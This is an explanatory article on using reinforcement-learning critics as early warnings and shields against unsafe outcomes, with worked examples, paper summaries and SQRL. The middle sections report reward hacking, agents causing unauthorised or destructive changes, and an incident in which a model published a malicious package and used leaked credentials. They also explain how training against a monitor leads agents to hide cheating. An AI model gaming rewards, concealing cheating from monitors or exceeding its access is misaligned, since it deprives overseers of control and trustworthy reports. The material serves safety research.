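# Using a model's own value estimates as an early warning of unsafe outcomes

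## What is a value estimate, and how could it warn of harm?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Many agents learn one function that picks actions and another, called a critic, that produces a value estimate, which is a prediction of how much reward is still to come from the present situation. Engineers mostly use critics during training, to sort good actions from bad ones, and often stop using them once the agent is deployed. But value estimates could also warn of harm while the agent is working. If a warehouse robot's estimate drops sharply halfway through a job, a person or a safety mechanism might step in before anything breaks. Whether this can work depends on exactly what the estimate predicts.

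### States, rewards and returns

In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe the problem as a loop. At each time step the agent observes a state, which should contain everything about the past that still matters for the future. The agent picks an action, and the environment then produces a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In an example from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a robot collects empty soda cans. Its state is its battery charge, and its actions are to search, wait or go home to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery dies and somebody has to rescue it.

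The return is the total reward from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after fifteen steps is worth 0.86 now. Murphy also reads $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so $\gamma = 0.95$ with ten steps a second gives a horizon of about two seconds. This matters for early warning because a crash ten seconds away is a hundred steps off, and such an estimate counts it at $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, of its full weight.

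The value of a state is the average return from that state when the agent follows its policy. The value of an action is the average return when the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

Both depend on the policy. The same wet bend in the road has a high value for a careful driver and a low one for a reckless driver.

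A critic is a learned approximation of $V$ or $Q$. If it predicts reward or success on the agent's job, it is a task critic. Sutton (1988) pointed out in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* that the same learning methods can predict any event. Suppose a designer replaces the task reward with a 1 when a defined harm occurs, ends the run there, and gives 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, the result is a failure critic, whose output estimates the probability of that harm.

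### A corridor with a pit

An agent starts at square C in a corridor of five squares, A to E, with a pit beyond A and a goal beyond E. At every step it moves left or right with equal probability. This is Sutton and Barto's random walk with a pit added at one end. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and there is no discounting. The value of a square is therefore the probability of reaching the goal from there.

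The Bellman equation makes it possible to compute these values without simulating a single walk. It sets the value of a state equal to the average, over everything that might happen next, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the following state:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s',r} p(s',r|s,a)\,\big[r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to reward $r$ and next state $s'$. In the corridor the equation shrinks to school arithmetic:

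$$V(A) = \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 V(B), \quad V(B) = \tfrac12 V(A) + \tfrac12 V(C), \quad \dots, \quad V(E) = \tfrac12 V(D) + \tfrac12 \cdot 1$$

Every square's value is the average of its two neighbours' values, so the values rise in equal steps from 0 in the pit to 1 at the goal. Squares A to E therefore have values of 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6.

In one walk, the agent moves through C, D, C, B and A, then falls into the pit. The values are 0.50, 0.67, 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0. The value peaks at D, four steps before the fall, and drops at every step from there. A detector that checks only whether the agent is in the pit gives no warning at B, even though two in three walks from B end in the pit. The basic case for a value-based warning is that the value can drop before any harm occurs.

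The low value at A depends on the coin-flipping policy as much as on the square. An agent that always walked right would be perfectly safe there. Action values show how much the choice of step matters. At B, a step left is worth $V(A) = 0.17$ and a step right is worth $V(C) = 0.50$.

Solving the equations requires knowing $p$, and for a real robot nobody does. A critic learns from experience instead, usually by temporal-difference (TD) learning. Sutton explains the idea with a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If Monday's forecast is 50% and Tuesday's is 75%, a TD method raises the forecast for days like Monday straight away, without waiting for Saturday. In its simplest form the rule is

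$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the TD error, the gap between one prediction and the next, which uses slightly more information. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap each update closes.

If every square starts at 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a first walk that ends in the pit changes only $V(A)$, which falls to 0.45 when the agent drops from A. The earlier moves produce no error because they are between squares with equal values. If the second walk steps from B to A, $V(B)$ falls to 0.495. The lower values spread backwards from the pit one square at a time, so the squares where a warning would come earliest are the last to get it. Sutton noted this slowness and proposed a family of methods that spread each error over several earlier states. In the textbook's run with these settings, the estimates after 100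 walks are about as close to the true values as they ever get, and they keep fluctuating with the latest outcomes.

TD methods learn from successive predictions, which is an advantage where harm is rare. Sutton describes a player who reaches a board position known from long experience to lose 90% of the time, arrives there from a position never seen before, and wins anyway. A method that learns only from final results marks the new position as winning, while a TD method marks it as bad because it led to a bad position. A critic can therefore learn from a near miss even though no harm followed. The lesson is wrong in the unusual case where the bad position always leads to a win when reached from the new one, and Sutton conceded that TD methods are more prone to this error than methods that learn from outcomes.

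### Display, alarm and shield

The simplest way to use a value estimate is to show it to a person, as chess broadcasts do with an evaluation bar, and let that person decide what to do.

An alarm adds a threshold. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), which deals with robots controlled by a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, gives the formal version. A runtime monitor turns everything observed up to time $t$ into a score $s(\tau_t)$, and higher scores mean less resemblance to a successful run. The alarm time is the first moment at which the score exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

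$$T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\}$$

If the score never reaches the threshold, the alarm time is infinite. With a task critic, the alarm instead sounds when the value drops too low. *ValueFormer* (2026) uses a single robot critic to weight the policy's training data, and the critic's frame-by-frame output can also raise an alert during deployment.

A shield acts by itself. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted motor racing, describes a mechanism that continuously monitors proposed actions and modifies any that would compromise future safety. In the variant that *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines, the mechanism hands control to a backup policy. A shield in the corridor might block any action worth less than 0.2. It would let the agent stand at B but block the step to the left. It needs action values, or some other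 way of predicting where an action leads, because it has to evaluate the step before the agent takes it. A shield's mistakes are also more serious than a display's, which may only waste someone's attention, because a shield changes what the machine does.

All of these uses rest on the claim that a score for the whole future can warn earlier than a check for present violations. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, give the formal reason, which is that some states are not failures themselves but lead to failure on every path. A controller that only avoids failing at each step can enter such a state without breaking any rule. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, make the same point with two examples. A rule against collisions is of little help once a collision is unavoidable, and a car accelerating towards a busy junction without enough room to brake is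 already in danger. The other example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. If it leaves to carry in the groceries, it has not yet broken the rule, but the risk grows with every minute it stays away.

ProbGuard computes the same kind of quantity as a critic, though it has no critic in the usual sense. It reduces each situation to a list of yes-or-no facts (stove on, agent in kitchen) and counts how often one such list follows another in past runs. From those counts it calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from then on, and it raises an alarm when that probability falls below a threshold. In driving scenarios, Wang and colleagues got warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation at a threshold that raised no false alarms. Stricter thresholds gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning but were not free of false alarms.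 Both figures are maxima, so typical warnings may be shorter.

### How to score an alarm

The corridor is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how well an alarm performs. If 1,000 agents start from C, on average 500 fall into the pit. One alarm sounds when an agent first reaches B, where the value drops below 0.4. A later alarm sounds when an agent first reaches A, where the value drops below 0.2.

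| | Alarm at B | Alarm at A |
|---|---|---|
| Walks with an alarm | 750 | 600 |
| Falls preceded by an alarm | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Goals reached despite an alarm | 250 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 83% |
| Mean lead time | 6.7 steps | 3.7 steps |

Sensitivity is the share of bad outcomes for which the alarm sounded. It is 100% here because every run that ends in the pit must cross both squares. A faulty monitor that missed 100 of the 500 falls would have a sensitivity of 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that set off the alarm, which is 250 out of 500 for the alarm at B. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are followed by harm, which is 500 out of 750 for the same alarm.

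PPV depends heavily on how common the harm is. If the sensitivity stays at 100% and the false-alarm rate at 20%, but only 10 runs in 1,000 end badly, there are 10 true alarms and 198 false ones, so the PPV is about 5%.

Lead time is the time between the alarm and the harm. A walk can go from B to harm in two steps, but many of the walks that end in harm first move back towards the middle, so the mean lead time is 6.7 steps. Moving the alarm from A to B gives three more steps of warning but adds 150 false alarms per 1,000 walks. A failure that raised no alarm has no lead time, so anyone comparing monitors has to decide how to count it. *ReAP* (2026), on robot failures, divides the time of the first alarm by the length of the run and counts a missed failure as 1, the latest possible time, so a monitor can't appear fast by catching only the easy cases.

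With a suitable reward, a value estimate even converts into a time. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 for each safe step and $-1/(1-\gamma)$ on failure, and derives from the value $V$ a lower bound on the expected number of steps to failure:

$$\mathbb{E}[T_F] \ge \log_\gamma \frac{1 - (1-\gamma)V}{2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a value of 5 means at least 13 steps before failure on average, and a value of 0 means at least 6.6. A particular run can fail sooner than this average bound, and any error in a learned estimate of $V$ causes an error in the calculated time.

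AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. After two steps of the corridor walk, each agent is at A, C or E, where the risk of falling is 83%, 50% or 17%. If we use these risks as scores and pair a random walk that will end in a fall with a random one that won't, the first has the higher score 59% of the time and the two tie 32% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.75. It is well below 1 even though the risks are exact, because even a perfect critic can't predict the remaining coin tosses, which will settle most of these walks.

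### Ranking is different from calibration

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* gives the example of a well-calibrated model that assigns some patients a 30% risk, and 30% of those patients have the event. The corridor risks are also well calibrated, since B's risk is 67% and 67% of walks from B end in the pit.

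A score can rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose five of ten runs fail, and a critic gives the successful runs risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% and the failing runs risks of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10%. Every failure ranks above every success, so the AUROC is 1. But the average predicted risk is 5.5%, while half the runs failed, and an alarm set to sound when the predicted risk exceeds 50% would never sound. Conversely, if half of all corridor walks end in a fall, a critic that assigns a 50% risk throughout every walk matches the overall frequency of falls exactly but has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

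Real models can also rank cases about equally well but differ in calibration. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a January 2026 study of deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in a deep vein), compared five models with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84. Two were well calibrated across the range of risk, while one overestimated and another underestimated the risk in parts of that range. Such errors are easy to miss because researchers check calibration far less often than ranking, according to *Calibration*, a 2019 review by Ben Van Calster and colleagues.

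How much this matters depends on how the estimate is used. An operator with fifty robots and time to inspect three needs only a good ranking, but one who weighs a displayed "30% risk" against the cost of stopping the line needs that figure to be accurate. An alarm falls between these cases. It can use a badly calibrated score if somebody sets the threshold from recorded failures and later runs resemble the recorded ones. In the example of the ten runs, a threshold of 5.5% would work.

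## Does a low expected reward mean danger?

A task critic predicts reward, which includes only what the designer chose to count. A low value means the agent will probably do its job badly, but many such failures hurt nobody. An agent can also hurt someone while doing its job well.

### Two states that a task critic ranks the wrong way round

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering a box and 0 for everything else. In state A, the box is stuck, so the robot has a 30% chance of delivering it and no chance of harming anyone. In state B, the robot is driving fast towards a blind corner. It has a 95% chance of delivering the box and a 5% chance of hitting a worker, which carries no penalty.

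| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Task critic (chance of success) | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Failure critic (chance of harm) | 0 | 0.05 |

An alarm that sounds when the value drops below 0.5 goes off in A but not in B. More training data would not help, because both of the task critic's estimates are already exact.

The designer could put a price on the harm. If hitting a worker costs $C$, in units where a delivery is worth 1, then B ranks below A when

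$$0.95 - 0.05\,C < 0.30, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad C > 13.$$

Most people would accept that an injury is worse than thirteen missed deliveries, but the penalty needed grows as the harm gets rarer. If the chance of a collision in B were one in a thousand, $C$ would have to exceed 650. It is also impossible to tell from a single number why it is low. At $C = 13$ both states are worth 0.30, although one robot needs help with a box and the other needs to slow down.

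Safe reinforcement learning usually estimates reward and danger separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes agents that train both a reward critic and a cost critic, which predicts the total of a separate safety cost. If the only cost is a 1 when the harm occurs, the cost critic serves as a failure critic, and an alarm can use it alone. For robots that follow written instructions, *SafeDojo* (2026) uses one part of the network to score task success and another to predict the probability of unsafe contact, because a robot can hit things while making progress or fail without touching anything.

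### How often failure and harm coincide

The two states are invented, and real agents might do most of their damage in runs that also fail. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) has data that can settle this for one kind of work. It gave 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets to 11 language models, and recorded separately whether each run met the user's goal and whether it changed anything without the user's authorisation. In one task the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint, and four of the eleven models also comment on a linked internal ticket. These are the results for the 156 tasks with an unambiguous request:

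| | Unauthorised change | No unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|
| Goal missed | 85 | 154 |
| Goal met | 60 | 1,417 |

A perfect task critic would raise an alarm on every run that will miss its goal and on no others. It would catch 85 of the 145 runs with an unauthorised change, a sensitivity of 59%, with a false-alarm rate of 10% and a PPV of 36%. That is much better than chance, since only 4% of the successful runs contain an unauthorised change. But it would miss the other 60, and no improvement to the critic could catch them, because those runs meet their goal. The benchmark measures whether changes were authorised, not how much damage they did, so a stray comment counts as much as an email to the wrong customer.

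The overlap between task failure and harm can be far smaller. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), coding agents completed 95% of tasks on average, and in 58% of all runs they completed the task but also caused a specific harm. One user asked for a script that merges two files and can safely run more than once. The agent met the second requirement by emptying one of the user's files. Since only about 5% of runs failed, a perfect alarm for task failure could catch at most 8% of harmful runs. Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which weaker agents had already caused harm, so the 58% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

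Task failure and harm can also overlap almost completely. *NOMOS* (2026) describes airline customer-service tests in which a forbidden cancellation corrupts the database that determines the score. Such a violation is always a task failure, so a task critic would also serve as a failure critic for it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) used a broader definition of violation, which also covers how well the agent dealt with the user, and found violations in about 27% of the successes credited to GPT-5 and up to 78% of those credited to a Mistral model. How well a task critic can warn of harm depends largely on how much of that harm the designer's reward already penalizes.

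### When harm earns reward

In state B the harm has no effect on the reward. Sometimes causing harm raises the reward, and then the value can climb as the harm gets closer. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gives a formal definition of this problem, known as reward hacking. A change of policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ is reward hacking if

$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad\text{but}\quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi),$$

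where $J$ is the average return, $R$ is the reward used in training and $R^*$ is the reward the designer intended. A task critic learns from $R$, so its estimates go up.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that phones companies to resolve billing disputes. Phoning outside business hours or skipping a bank's authentication steps can save time, so training on outcomes alone can favour breaking those rules. In the paper's simulated administration and customer-service work, agents trained this way solved their tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) similarly tests whether agents break constraints they understand to improve a performance target. The problem predates language models. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, reports that agents trained without constraints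 in Safety Gym's simulated environments earned high returns while violating the safety limits.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 was asked to hack a fictional company. Its prompt said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The model published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security vendor's live database. Anthropic found no evidence in any of the incidents that the models had goals beyond their assigned exercises. In another incident, the model stopped its attack once it realised the environment was real, but the Mythos 5 session timed out while the model was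 preparing another package.

Anthropic did not measure value estimates in these incidents, so nobody knows what a task critic would have shown. The timeline suggests that an alarm triggered by low value might have gone off at the wrong time. The model struggled for more than a thousand actions to register an account, going through email providers and looking for a phone number. A good task critic might have given low values throughout. Publishing the package was progress on the task, so the value could well have risen just as the harm began.

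### The case for reading the task critic anyway

A task critic has a large practical advantage because many training methods already produce one as a by-product, so nobody has to define harm, collect examples of it or wait for accidents. The critic's value estimate falls before many failures. Some failures are harmful in themselves, and in the office tasks, failed runs were also about nine times as likely as successful ones to contain an unauthorised change.

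The trend in a value estimate may be more useful than its level. *Q-OIL* (2026) examined when human supervisors took over from a learning agent. The value of the agent's action relative to the best available action was nearly the same whether or not the supervisor stepped in. The change in value over the previous $k$ steps, $V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$, did distinguish the two cases, with takeovers following a plateau or a fall. This is evidence that the trend matches people's sense of when a task has gone wrong, but it does not show that the trend predicts accidents, because a takeover is not itself a harm.

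A low or falling value doesn't mean that a person can help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a separate value function for deciding when to call a human. This function accounts for whether help is likely to improve progress and how expert the operator is.

Training also no longer produces a critic for many language-model agents. Li and Shi note that developers of these agents have largely dropped learned value functions and instead compare several runs of the same task. Anyone who wants a critic for such an agent has to train one separately, and could train a failure critic instead if there are enough examples of harm.

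### Safety margins

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same reward but measure how much a mistake would cost right now. They define the true criticality of a moment $t$ as the reward an agent would lose, on average, by taking $n$ random actions before going back to its policy:

$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[R_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma]$$

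$R_\gamma$ is the discounted return, and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the policy with those $n$ actions replaced. The safety margin is the largest number of random actions the agent can take before the expected loss exceeds a chosen tolerance.

In the corridor with the pit, an agent that always walks right reaches the goal from every square, so every square has a value of 1. At A, one random step leads into the pit half the time, so the criticality is 0.5. At B, one random step does not lower the expected reward, because the agent walks right again even if it lands on A, but two random steps lower it by 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.1, the margins at A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2 steps. Criticality can therefore show that a pit is close even when a competent agent's value does not.

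Measuring true criticality requires rerunning the future many times from the same moment, which is too slow for a working agent. Grushin and colleagues measured it beforehand in 1,000 episodes, along with a proxy that takes almost no time to compute. The proxy was the gap between the highest and lowest action value for an agent trained with APE-X, an algorithm that learns action values, and the gap between the highest and lowest log probability for one trained with A3C, which learns action probabilities. They used the paired measurements to build a table that converts the proxy into a margin intended to hold with about 95% confidence.

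They then ran 100 episodes of Beamrider, an Atari shooting game. With a tolerance of 0.5, the A3C agent's margin averaged 3.09 random actions over all moments but only 0.53 one step before its ship was destroyed. In 47% of the agent's losses, the proxy's value just before the loss was among its most critical 5%. If the proxy were unrelated to losing, that figure would be about 5%. Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising only 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the losses.

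This result is weaker support for value-based alarms than it appears. The 47% comes from action probabilities, and the agent whose proxy used value estimates reached only 22%. The result concerns the last step before the loss, which in a video game is only a fraction of a second earlier, and the experiment did not test whether a person could have saved the ship. False alarms would also be common, because flagging the most critical 5% of decisions would produce 100 alarms in an episode of 2,000 decisions with one loss.

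Criticality also relies on the agent's policy being good. An agent at A that always walks left loses nothing by taking a random step, because it was about to fall into the pit anyway. So true criticality can be low when the agent's own behaviour is the danger. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the proxy to stay high in many such cases because the agent has learned from similar situations where the choice of action mattered. Neither true criticality nor the proxy helps with state B, because a harm that doesn't affect the reward adds nothing to the reward lost.

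More recent work has used criticality mainly to train language-model agents. *CARL* (2025) estimated how much the choice of action affects the outcome in 294 states of a search agent. The effect varied widely between states, and the method concentrates training on those where it is largest. *Critical-State RL* (2026) looks for similar states in agents that use tools over several turns, also to find where training would help.

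### Shared blind spots

A critic is most useful as a check on a policy when its mistakes are unrelated to the policy's. But a critic trained alongside the policy learns from the same reward and the same runs, and often uses part of the same network. If that network cannot distinguish a glass door from an open doorway, the policy may drive the robot into the glass while the critic gives the move a high value.

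Some errors also persist because of how the agent collects data. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) analyses a method in which the agent takes either an expert's action or its own, whichever has the higher value estimate. When the expert's action has the higher estimate, the agent collects no new data about the alternatives, so an estimate that is too low for them stays too low. An alarm based on these estimates would repeatedly give false warnings. Estimates that are too high are more dangerous, because training steers the policy towards actions with high estimates, including overestimated ones. Bad results can correct these errors only while the critic is still learning.

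The Mythos 5 incident suggests that shared context can matter as well as shared training. Anthropic showed each piece of tool output from the incident, by itself, to separate instances of the same model, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic asked the separate instances directly, but the same model still gave a far better warning without the history of the run. A monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads the model's reasoning, missed this incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

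### Training against the score

A warning score can also stop tracking risk if training pushes the agent to lower it. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, analyses this with a simple model. An agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or give up. A monitor catches open cheating with probability $d_O$ and concealed cheating with probability $d_K$, and a cheat that it catches loses the reward of 1. Cheating costs $k$, and concealing it costs a further $c$. Concealment pays better than open cheating when

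$$d_O - d_K > c,$$

and on a task that the agent cannot solve honestly, giving up pays better than concealed cheating only when $d_K > 1 - c - k$.

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 40% of concealed cheating, and that cheating and concealing it each reduce the reward by 0.05. On an unsolvable task, open cheating earns 0.05 on average, concealed cheating earns 0.50 and giving up earns nothing, so training would favour concealment. The monitor would then flag 40% of these runs instead of 90%, which looks like progress even though the agent still cheats every time. On tasks that the agent is confident it can solve, the same penalty for detected cheating can restore honest work.

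Experiments partly support this. Hochberg summarises one in which researchers penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the reasoning model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. Hochberg also reanalysed 266 training runs of coding models that received a penalty based on a probe, a classifier used to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The models earned reward for passing a visible test, so Hochberg checked whether their code also passed hidden ones.

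A low probe score at the end of a run was poor evidence of good code. Of the 266 runs, 119 ended with low scores, but in 75 of these the pass rate on all tests was more than 10 percentage points below the pass rate on the visible test. Hochberg then applied the same probe to a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the outputs. This check flagged 42 of the 75. Penalising the score did not backfire overall, since runs with stronger penalties failed less often. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and in 13 of 90 runs with the strongest one.

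None of these experiments used a value estimate as the monitor, but the parallel is close because many agents learn by adjusting their policy towards actions their critic values highly. If an alarm triggers when the critic's value is low, training already pushes these agents to keep that value above the alarm's threshold. A failure critic has the same weakness if the designer also uses its output as a penalty in training.

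### Ways to make the warning more independent

One remedy is to train the alarm, a failure critic, on separate data such as recorded accidents and other agents' runs, including situations that the monitored agent rarely enters. This reduces the overlap in experience but doesn't remove it if both networks process the same camera images in similar ways.

Freezing a monitor and keeping it out of training addresses the pressure that training puts on its score. Hochberg recommends holding out a monitor that developers don't use to train the agent or to choose between versions of it, and comparing its flags with those of the training monitor. If the held-out monitor is better at catching concealed cheating but otherwise equally accurate, a persistent difference between their flags is a sign of concealment. Agreement is weaker evidence that the agent isn't concealing anything, because agents trained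 against one probe have also evaded some probes that weren't used in their training.

Of these remedies, only explicit harm labels address state B directly. Li and Shi penalized destructive commands while training a small language model in a command-line environment. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while task success did not change significantly from around 10%. They used the labels to improve the agent, not to raise alarms, but the result means the labels carried information about harm that the task outcome lacked. However, a label can only cover a harm that somebody has defined, and people do not always agree on the definition. When three annotators judged 106 of the changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, they reached no clear majority on 28.

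## How does a failure critic block or replace an action?

A failure critic becomes a shield when its score determines whether a proposed action goes ahead. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simple example, Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL).

### From a label to a risk score

The designer supplies a yes-or-no label, $I(s)$, which is 1 if the robot has failed in state $s$, for example by falling over, and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the run. It is easy to recognise a fall but hard to list every posture that leads to one, so the critic has to learn the dangerous postures from the falls. Its score for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

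$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

In a failed state the score is 1. In any other state it is the average score of the next state and action, multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$. The critic is a neural network that learns by the TD method.

A critic can learn to predict failures only from examples of them, so SQRL splits training into two phases. During pre-training, the robot practises an easier task in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. During fine-tuning, it learns the task the designer wants it to do, and the critic blocks risky actions from the start.

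The blocking works by masking. The shield sets the probability of every action with a score above a threshold $\varepsilon$ to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\bar\pi(a|s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a|s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \le \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A robot's movements vary continuously, so the program can't check them all. It draws candidates from the policy, discards those that score above the threshold and chooses among the rest. If none are left, it takes the candidate with the lowest score. In the experiments, these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot but kept it from earning much reward for the rest of the run. During pre-training, the program picks actions just below the threshold because they give the most information about where the boundary lies.

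### Why the critic has to take the shield into account

The risk of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. In the corridor with the pit, suppose there is no discounting and the threshold is 0.2. If the agent chooses each direction by flipping a coin, the risk of a step is the chance of eventually falling into the pit from the square it leads to. A step right from C leads to D, where that chance is one in three, so the shield blocks it. The shield blocks eight of the ten possible steps, including every step from A, B and C.

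Now suppose the critic predicts what will happen with the shield left on. The shield stops the step from A into the pit, so the agent can't fall from any square. Every other step therefore has a risk of 0, and the shield blocks only that one step instead of eight.

Srinivasan and colleagues faced the same problem with real training data, which include reckless actions from early policies. The critic rates a cautious action as dangerous if a reckless one usually follows it in the data. They therefore collected the critic's data with the shield on and trained the critic from a small, separate store of recent runs.

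Their program departed from the theory by drawing the next action from the policy without the shield when it calculated the right-hand side of the equation. A new critic rates most actions as dangerous, so masking with it would have rejected many safe ones. Because the calculation left out the shield, the scores in the experiments may still overstate the risk somewhat.

### A new task behind the shield

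Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained policy and trains it on a new reward. The shield filters every action, and a penalty in the policy's objective makes it less likely to propose risky ones, so the shield intervenes less often over time. The penalty also exposes the critic to the training pressure that Hochberg analysed.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated domains. In a navigation task, an agent with unreliable steering could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer route around them. With SQRL, it fell into the lava in about 1% of runs while learning. In the second domain, a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to speed up to 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time with SQRL, and about three times as often with the same learning algorithm but no critic. In the third, a five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further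 than it had in pre-training. SQRL dropped the cube less often than the methods it was compared with, but the algorithm without a critic was better at turning it.

In the navigation task, the agent took the long way round at a threshold of 0.05 and went straight between the pits at 0.2.

### Discounting hides distant failures

In the SQRL equation, a certain failure $n$ steps away has a score of $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a failure 20 steps away scores 0.12, so a shield with a threshold of 0.2 lets the action through, although the failure is certain and the critic is exact. The score first exceeds 0.2 when the failure is 15 steps away. In general, the shield can react to a certain failure only when

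$$n < \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln \gamma}.$$

The default settings in *Learning to be Safe* were $\gamma = 0.7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which give six steps of warning. The walking robot's runs lasted up to 500 steps. Six steps may be enough to regain balance after a stumble, but they are too few for a vehicle that needs ten steps to brake.

Discounting also means that the threshold is no longer a probability of failure. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a score of 0.12 can come from a certain failure 20 steps away or from a 13.5% chance of failing at the next step. Small risks can also add up without ever triggering the shield. Suppose a robot has a 4% chance of falling at every step. With $\gamma = 0.7$, its score is always

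$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.7}{1 - 0.7 \times 0.96} = 0.085,$$

which is below 0.1, so the shield never intervenes. Over 100 steps, the robot has a 98% chance of falling.

A designer can raise $\gamma$. With a threshold of 0.1, $\gamma$ would have to be at least 0.977 to catch a failure that is certain to happen in 100 steps. But the critic then has to learn from events much further in the future, which is harder.

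*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) replaces the discounted score with a fixed window. Its critic predicts whether a four-legged robot will get through the next $H$ steps without failing. A failure anywhere in the window makes the label "unsafe", although training gives distant failures less weight. In simulations with stronger pushes than in training, including on rougher ground, a window of 25 steps (half a second) worked best. A window of 50 steps tended to do worse. Its critic was harder to train and more cautious, so the shield intervened more often and sometimes caused more failures.

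### What to do instead

SQRL replaces a risky action with another drawn from the same policy. This simple method works if the policy can produce a safe action. If every candidate is unsafe, SQRL can only pick the least risky one.

Ju and colleagues make the smallest change that keeps the safety score from dropping faster than a set limit. The limit gets stricter as the score approaches a minimum. In their settings, the minimum is 0.5, and the score may lose at most half its distance to that minimum in one step. A score of 0.9, for example, can drop no lower than 0.7 in the next step.

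Suppose the robot is about to push off with a force of 1.0, and the critic predicts that this will lower the score to 0.6. The action has to change enough to raise the prediction by 0.1. If the score falls by 0.5 for each extra unit of force, the shield reduces the force by 0.2, to 0.8. For an action with many components, the formula is

$$u^* = u^0 + \frac{[\,c - a^\top u^0\,]_+}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\,a.$$

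Here $u^0$ is the proposed action, $a$ is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and the bracket is the shortfall, or zero if there is none. The full version adds a term that relaxes the condition when several copies of the critic disagree.

Because the correction is a formula, Ju and colleagues can calculate during training how a change in the policy would affect the corrected action. They use this to penalise the gap between the proposed and corrected actions, so the policy learns to propose actions that need little correction.

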